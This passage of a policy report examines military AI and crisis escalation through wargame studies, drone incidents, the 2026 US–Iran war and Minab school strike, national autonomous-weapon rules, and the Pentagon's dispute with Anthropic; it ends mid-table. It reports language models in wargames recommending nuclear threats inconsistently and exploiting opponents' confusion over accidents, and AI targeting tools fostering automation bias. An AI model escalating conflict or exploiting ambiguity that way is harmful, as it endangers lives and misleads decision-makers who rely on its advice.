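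OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these studies, so the rates for particular models are out of date. The sensitivity to rules and wording is more likely to last, since it has appeared in several generations of models. The concern also predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military once replaced human players with computer models in wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear weapons were used more often.

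AI Frontiers makes the more basic objection that no leader will let a machine decide on nuclear war. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control. None of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces concerned nuclear decisions. States have also made pledges about human control over these decisions. Payne agrees that nobody proposes giving such decisions to language models, but he worries, as do Jensen and colleagues, that the models will influence the assessments and options leaders see. That danger depends on how people treat a machine's advice.

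### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine so much that one stops looking for its errors. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, doubted the warning and reported a malfunction to his superiors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer who has learned to rely on an AI system might not question it.

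According to the article, the danger will probably change over time. When a technology is new, people often overestimate it and miss its mistakes. Later they may trust it too little, perhaps because of a well-publicised failure. Too little trust can also cause harm, for example when an officer ignores a correct warning. Speed makes overconfidence worse because people under time pressure rely on quick judgement and check less.

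In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task and varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could increase automation bias by giving them confidence before they have learned how the system fails. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task at no personal risk, so trained officers may behave differently.

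Automation bias could weaken human control without any change in the rules. A policy may require an officer to approve each target, but the approval means little if the officer almost always accepts what the software proposes. The experiments with language models make this more worrying, because a model that confidently recommends threatening nuclear force may not repeat that recommendation when asked again.

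### Does a rival's AI alarm people?

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis games in which it randomly varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on strategy, as players tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever the rival's level of AI. If greater AI capability frightened people into stronger action, the players should have escalated more against the more advanced rival.

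The human teams in Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan Strait game gave a similar result. Before the teams made their first decisions, the researchers told each one, at random, that a new AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither description changed what the teams did. In the next stage, the president had used the weapon, which had accidentally killed members of China's maritime militia. Half the teams now faced a China that wanted to escalate and half a China that wanted to preserve the status quo, and this difference affected their decisions.

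Both results fit Herz's view that fear comes from uncertainty about what others intend. They count against the idea that more capable machines are enough to provoke a stronger reaction. But small experiments can miss quite large effects. With 48 teams split evenly into two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 86% in the share of teams choosing an action, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise. They would probably have missed an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of teams opening fire. Reading about a rival's AI is also very different from facing weapons that react within seconds.

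In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people. Once machines can act on their own, each side must also understand what the other's machines will do and how they will interpret its moves.

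RAND's result matches the scenario of clashing swarms that Altmann and Sauer described, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. RAND ran no matching game with slower weapons, so the result can't be used to estimate how much speed mattered. Wong and colleagues recommend wargaming more scenarios. The game shows that experienced people can find this kind of escalation plausible when they play it out, but not how often it would happen.

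### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg used games with national security professionals to test his view that drones often dampen escalation. Different groups faced the same crisis, except that the enemy had shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. This isolates the effect of losing a crew better than real incidents can, because states send drones and crewed aircraft on different missions.

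According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, no team proposed a retaliatory strike after losing a drone, and every team chose to retaliate after losing a crewed aircraft. A split this complete is convincing even with few teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and half of all teams would retaliate regardless, two groups of four teams would split this completely only once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg also checked the pattern with a survey experiment.

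His explanation is partly practical and partly emotional. A government can replace a drone, and it has no funeral to hold or prisoner to recover, so both sides can treat the incident as a financial loss. This is good evidence against the claim that more machines always make crises worse, because in at least one common kind of incident they remove a strong motive to escalate.

The games measure only what happens after a loss, so they cannot show whether this restraint outweighs the additional incidents that drones cause. They also do not test whether a government would still be patient after losing its tenth drone in a month, or a drone that was protecting its nuclear submarines. Actual shootdowns can help answer some of these questions.

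Machines played different roles in Lin-Greenberg's games and RAND's, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results about whether machines make escalation more likely. In Lin-Greenberg's games, the drone was the target, and people had time to discuss how to respond. In RAND's game, machines took part in the action and moved faster than people could. A state has one less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine instead of a crew, but if it lets machines respond, nobody has time to consider the decision and perhaps choose against it. Autonomous drones could have both effects in the same week if one were shot down and another fired back before anyone had looked at the evidence.

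The restraint also depends on nobody dying. In the Taiwan Strait game, the AI weapon killed people on the other side. The teams played the Americans dealing with China's response, so the game did not measure how Chinese leaders would have reacted to the deaths. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that they would have felt more pressure to retaliate than if the weapon had sunk an uncrewed boat. If both sides replaced crewed forces with uncrewed ones, crises could therefore be calmer at sea or in the air, where machines can fight machines, but much less so near towns or bases.

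### Automated nuclear threats

Machines can also make a threat harder to withdraw. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) on whether a nuclear threat is more believable when an automated system would carry it out. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Threats backed by automated launch systems could be more credible than other nuclear threats because they left humans less control.

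The result supports Schelling's suggestion that automation gives a rival less reason to test its opponent's resolve. But if the rival doesn't give in, or if the warning system makes a mistake, nobody may be able to prevent the war. The survey measures the appeal of automated threats better than their danger, because respondents can say how believable a threat seems but cannot experience a false alarm. The result also gives a government that wants to look resolute a reason to remove human control, which could start a rule-weakening loop if its rival felt obliged to do the same.

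Threats were much less effective against Payne's language models, which stepped down after only 27% of explicit conditional threats. The studies differ too much to show that people are easier to coerce than software. The survey respondents had no opponent to fight and no territory to win. But a government that expects its threats to work on human leaders should be less confident if those leaders are reading a model's advice.

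### Shared rules and institutions

These experiments varied the weapon, the opponent, the deadline, the wording or whether a crew was lost. None compared rivals who shared binding rules or an institution with otherwise identical rivals who did not, and in most of them fragmented governance was part of the background. They can therefore provide evidence on whether military AI makes crises worse, but not on whether a shared institution would ease them.

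Payne's games would be easy to adapt to test whether a shared institution reduces escalation. A model that had an accident could admit it publicly, but its opponent could not verify the claim, and the models sometimes treated the confusion as an advantage. In a new experiment, a joint monitoring centre could tell both sides in half the games which moves were accidents. If those games escalated less than the others, that would be evidence that such a centre helps. A third group of games, in which each side instead received better intelligence of its own, would test whether only a shared institution can help. If these games escalated as little as those with the centre, the institution would not be necessary, at least for identifying accidents.

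Such an experiment would also need human players, or at least models whose behaviour researchers had checked against people's. Writers in War on the Rocks argue that both AI players and the games need calibrating, and propose a scientific campaign to do it. Without that work, a finding that a monitoring centre reduces escalation among three language models might be weak evidence that it would do so between two governments.

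The arms-control questions from Jensen and colleagues come closest to this report's subject, although they treat an agreement as something to accept or reject, not as a condition both rivals already live under. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its responses and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often than not. These questions allowed only yes or no. When the researchers allowed other answers, 14 of 24 responses gave one, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Conditional cooperation also sustains restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can find out soon enough whether the other has met the conditions.

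## Recent wars and border crises

Real crises involve the deaths and political pressure that wargames lack, but nobody can rerun them with one feature changed. They are most useful for finding out who or what made each decision. In five cases since 2019, armed rivals confronted each other with drones or AI. For each case, the questions are what the two sides used, how each responded to the other, what stopped or widened the fighting, and whether autonomy or a lack of shared rules changed the outcome. Much of the evidence comes from the governments involved.

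| Case | Well established | Claimed by one side | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone near the Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | Iran shot it down with a missile | Iran spared a crewed US aircraft nearby (Iran) | Whether the drone was in Iranian airspace |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Both used drones and missiles, and India lost aircraft | Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in one night (India) | How many aircraft India lost, and whether Washington brokered the ceasefire |
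| Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Drones launched from lorries destroyed bombers | Software took over when drones lost their signal (Ukraine) | Aircraft hit: 41 (Ukraine) or about 20 (US officials) |
| Russian drones in Poland, September 2025 | About 20 drones crossed the border, and NATO jets shot some down | Jamming sent drones off course (Belarus) | Whether Russia meant them to cross |
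| US–Iran war, 2026 | US forces used AI tools and one-way attack drones | Humans made every final decision to strike (US) | How far AI contributed to the bombing of a school |

### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

The American drone was a large surveillance aircraft worth more than $100 million. Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. He said the strikes would have killed 150 people, which he called out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian military computers, according to American officials, and imposed new sanctions.

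Trump's reasoning was close to that of the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, who did not retaliate for a lost drone. But Trump approved a strike, which the players never proposed. Restraint was easier because no crew had died, but it was not guaranteed. Seven years later, the United States struck Iran after accusing it of downing an Army helicopter gunship, according to the timeline in *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (Goel, 2026). The contrast fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, although by then the two countries had been at war for three months and the United States needed less provocation to strike.

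Autonomy played no part in the shootdown, since people controlled both the drone and the weapon that hit it. Both governments accepted that a state may defend its own airspace, but they published conflicting maps of where the drone had been. A flight record that both trusted would therefore have been more useful than a new treaty on drones.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps, and many drones followed over the next two days. Pakistan said India was using the Harop, an Israeli-made drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. India said it had knocked out an air defence radar at Lahore. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and by that evening they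 had agreed to stop.

The drones added a stage between the first strikes and the attacks on air bases. They may have delayed the air base attacks by giving each government a way to respond without risking pilots. They may also have made those attacks easier, because some of the drones targeted radars. Public evidence doesn't show which effect was stronger.

A Harop can home in on radar signals or follow an operator's commands, and neither government has published how the ones used in May were operated. If some selected radars on their own, people had already decided to attack air defences.

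The two armies' directors of military operations arranged the ceasefire over the telephone line between them, though Trump announced it first and claimed credit. This weakens the claim that only an institution spanning both rivals can stop a crisis from feeding on itself, unless the telephone line counts as such an institution. The ceasefire did not limit any weapons, and both countries kept buying drones.

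### Bombers in Russia and drones in Poland

Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of 1 June 2025 used cheap drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear policy lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. If attacks on nuclear forces reliably set off a crisis loop, this one should have done so.

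Vladimir Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles, and its defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But by Ukraine's count Russia had already sent 472 drones on the night before the operation, so the retaliation is hard to distinguish from Russia's routine attacks. Peace talks planned for the day after the operation went ahead in Istanbul. Jervis's point about secure retaliation explains the outcome better than any feature of the drones does, because Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles and did not need to use its remaining bombers before it lost them.

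Ukraine's security service said that pilots controlled the drones through mobile networks and that software took over when the signal failed. Even if that is true, people had spent more than a year planning the attack and had chosen which bases to strike.

On the night of 9 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland, and it was unclear whether Russia had intended this. Many of the drones were apparently unarmed decoys. Polish and Dutch jets shot down up to four. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies, and the alliance sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank. Nobody died, and Polish officials later said that a missile from one of their own jets had probably caused the worst damage, to a house.

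Poland's government called the drone incursion deliberate, Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Trump said it might have been a mistake. Such excuses are easier to offer and accept when a weapon is uncrewed, which probably helped to keep the response small. Uncrewed weapons also let a government probe its neighbour's defences at little risk. Poland's most senior general confirmed that Belarus had warned Poland that drones were on their way, so even hostile neighbours could pass on a useful warning without a new agreement.

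### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and onboard targeting

The arming loop is easiest to see in Ukraine in the contest over how pilots control their drones:

1. As FPV drones spread in 2023, both armies jammed the radio links between pilot and drone.
2. Drone makers switched to other frequencies, and jammers followed them.
3. In 2024 Russia began to field drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine was using its own by early 2025.
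4. Both sides hung nets over supply roads and hunted the crews that launched the drones.
5. Developers on both sides added software that completes the attack when the link drops.

This is better evidence than two rising production totals, because each change was a response to something specific the enemy did. Cheaper components alone would not explain why anyone loads a small drone with ten kilometres of glass fibre. But the evidence comes from a war in which both sides were already fighting for survival, so it is a weak guide to whether rivals at peace would react as fast. It also concerns the kinds of weapon they built more than the number.

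Jamming gives militaries a reason to reduce human control, since a drone that needs no pilot has no link to jam. Fibre-optic drones also defeat jamming, but the pilot keeps control until impact. The choice between cable and software is partly practical, because cable is heavy, snags on trees and limits range. In the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026, described earlier, Russian operators sent drones with no radio link, which went well beyond letting software steer the last few hundred metres.

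In March 2026, every Ukrainian company that spoke with Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The companies have reputations to protect, but if their accounts are accurate, jamming had led both sides to change their hardware and had not yet led these firms to remove the operator's final decision.

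### The 2026 war between the United States and Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 involved AI in targeting on a much larger scale. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), called the effort nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

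CENTCOM's main tool was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. Accounts differ on how much it did. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on two unnamed sources, that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) gives Claude the smaller job of scanning and summarising documents, though he also says that Maven can suggest targets. Cooper confirmed that his command used advanced AI tools but did not name them. According to DefenseScoop, he said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

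*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets; Maven did much of that work in several minutes. In Schelling's terms, faster targeting may have raised the expected reward for striking first. That expectation proved wrong when Iran hit Israel and American bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, then attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Hezbollah joined from Lebanon. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

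Political decisions governed most of what followed. Goel's timeline lists a ceasefire in April, failed talks over uranium and the strait, an American blockade and then a memorandum in June. The memorandum broke down in July when attacks on ships led to American strikes, which led to further attacks. This looks like a crisis loop, but many of the moves were days apart, which left enough time for mediators to fly in. In August Trump cancelled a planned assault at the request of governments in the region. On 9 November, six days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he declared the war "militarily, effectively over".

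The conflict continued at sea. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported in early December that the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels and that a British naval monitor had counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Iran said it would keep the strait closed until Washington met its seven conditions. A limit on military AI would not have satisfied any of those conditions, and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began before Maven.

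The United States also used long-range one-way attack drones in combat for the first time during the war. The drone, LUCAS, is based on Iran's Shahed-136, according to The War Zone's *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral*. Copying a rival's weapon and using it against that rival is a fairly pure case of two sides arming in response to each other. Cooper told Congress in May that Iran had stopped using cheap drones, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. CENTCOM describes LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but Good Morning America explains that under Pentagon policy this can mean only that nobody needs to intervene after a person has selected the target, which is less than full autonomy.

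### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its internal investigation by late November. The fullest account comes from officials who described the investigation anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried.

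The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered in Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Sources disagree about how much the software was to blame. The officials said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale information, which would be automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a different account, which three sources gave to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development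 platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officers ignored them for "expediency". Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought that AI could have spotted the school. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that better software could have helped.

All these accounts are compatible with a simpler explanation, that people had a bad record in front of them and too little time or inclination to check it. The same thing happened without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. Faster software increases the number of records that pass through in a day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the units that check for danger to civilians, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. At ten minutes a target,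 one person working day and night would need about a week to look at 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about 17 hours. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied the first use of AI targeting in American strikes in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

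A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as international law already required. But the mission's report is not binding on the United States, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out, and no outside body can make the Pentagon publish its own report. Fragmented governance therefore hindered checking and enforcement in this case. Its effect on escalation is harder to find, because Iran was already under attack and its supreme leader had been killed, so it had ample reason to retaliate even without the strike on the school.

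### What the Patriot inquiries found

Official inquiries have described an older automation failure in more detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three men. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as a radar-homing missile because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The jet's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery was new to its position and lacked the communications to check with headquarters. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

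The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a low error rate was a serious problem. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

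Rival forces that patrol near each other for years would also have many harmless encounters, so even a very low error rate could eventually kill someone. The Patriots hit their own side, which had no reason to retaliate. A mistake against a rival need not start a war either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. About two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, mainly because eight years of war had exhausted it.

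### Escalation without a human decision

No machine in these cases is known to have widened a conflict without a human decision to attack. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its own target, but its operators had sent it to attack during a war in its fifth year. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones able to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had selected and killed a person unaided.

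Naval mines are a much older technology, but they come close to autonomous weapons because nobody has to fire them. Iran says that tankers in the Strait of Hormuz have hit its mines, although CBS News notes that Iran rarely offers evidence. A mine could renew a crisis on a day when no one in Tehran had decided to attack, though whoever laid it knew that could happen.

Warnings about AI go beyond what these events show. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) says that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions risks unintended engagements and unpredictable escalation. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* suggests that its prediction of catastrophically fast decisions may already have come true in Iran. Minab supports the concern about haste, but it does not show that a machine started or widened the war, which two governments had planned.

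Secrecy makes the absence of a documented case less reassuring. Armed forces rarely publish their drones' settings, and CENTCOM declined to say how many LUCAS drones it had used. Outsiders do not know how many of Maven's proposals officers rejected, or how long they spent on each. If officers rejected one in five, they were probably checking the proposals, but a rejection rate of one in a thousand would mean that either the software was very good or they were barely checking.

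Governments also have reasons to mislead. They may prefer to call an accidental attack deliberate, or to blame a deliberate one on a malfunction, and outsiders might be unable to tell the difference without the weapon's own data. Most of what is publicly known about errors in AI-assisted targeting concerns the United States, where officials talk to reporters and members of Congress ask questions. Even there, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) found no final accounting of Minab after more than 120 days. A comparable failure in Russia or Iran might never become public.

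## National rules on military AI

The forces in these wars operated under rules their own governments had written. A rival deciding whether to keep its own limits needs to know how strict the other side's rules are, who can set them aside, and whether it would find out if that happened.

### The Pentagon's directive and its 2026 strategy

The most detailed public rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and had its last published revision in January 2023. It permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting, so a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can act with less supervision than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

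Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins, and again before troops receive it. They examine its testing, safeguards and legality. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need the review. That exempts drones such as Ukraine's Lupynis, whose pilot marks the target. The directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because they are not weapons.

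Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated delay as a greater risk than AI that does not behave quite as intended. It created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth also ordered, in a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so lawful uses can include them. The main remaining limit is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite on its own authority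 as long as it notifies Congress.

### China, Russia, the European Union and Britain

China has told diplomats which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable, but it has not published a directive on how its own forces approve them. Its papers for the CCW in 2018 and 2022 list five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention throughout its task.
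- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

China considers an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics on China's list, and few generals would want such a weapon. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war. A drone that chooses its own targets could therefore be acceptable if it complies with that law and has a working recall command.

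Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. Russian diplomats define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance may be large, since a drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding and enforced through inspectors and fines. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. These allies therefore chose to keep military AI out of an institution they already shared. They did agree not to let the European Defence Fund pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control, but a member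 state can still build such weapons at its own expense.

Britain's main rulebook, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but in 2024 it turned down a House of Lords committee's request to define the term. One line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* cites a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. The government's position may be changing, but one secondhand line is too little evidence to conclude that it has.

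| | What the rules require | Who can set them aside | Who checks | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Room for human judgement; senior review of most autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary can waive the review | Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress | The directive, but not each approval or waiver |
| China | No weapons with all five characteristics | Not public | Not public | Diplomatic papers |
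| Russia | Compliance with existing law | Not public | Not public | Diplomatic papers |
| European Union | Nothing for purely military AI, apart from the funding condition | Member states, when they use their own money | The European Commission, for projects it funds | Funding rules, but not national arsenals |
| United Kingdom | Risk assessments, responsible officers and legal reviews | Ministers can change the policy | The Ministry of Defence | The rulebook and answers to Parliament, but not the legal reviews |

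The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how much national definitions of autonomous weapons differ. The United States would class an equivalent drone as an autonomous weapon and require senior approval or a waiver. The drone would probably fall outside China's ban because, although its operators could not stop it without a radio link, nothing suggests that it was learning new abilities in flight. Russia could call it ordnance. All three governments could therefore field such a drone and truthfully say that they had followed their own rules on autonomous weapons.

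### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government's suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024 and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

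In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. It also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

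The government argued mainly that military decisions belong to elected leaders and their appointees, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception, which could be dangerous during a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, pointing to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

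Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could stop it if it later changed its position.

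On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he signed the formal supply-chain risk designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

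OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The contract language it published allows all lawful purposes, but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition, since Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve an attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so later, looser policies would not apply to its models. Outsiders have seen only excerpts and can't confirm this. Amodei, who runs a competitor, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

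### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair hearing. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, or that it could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Her permanent injunction blocks the wider measures, including the order to contractors.

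The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority held it was enough that the company's training shaped what the model would do. Claude had already refused some requests from researchers at one government agency, although, according to Lin's ruling, the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

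Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

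On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts.

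### Did rivals cause the changes?

The main public changes since 2023 give the rule-weakening loop limited support.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09 and keeps senior review | Kept | New technology |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act comes into force without covering military AI | Left to states | National security belongs to member states |
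| November 2024 | Britain issues its defence AI rulebook | Tightened | To carry out its policy of 2022 |
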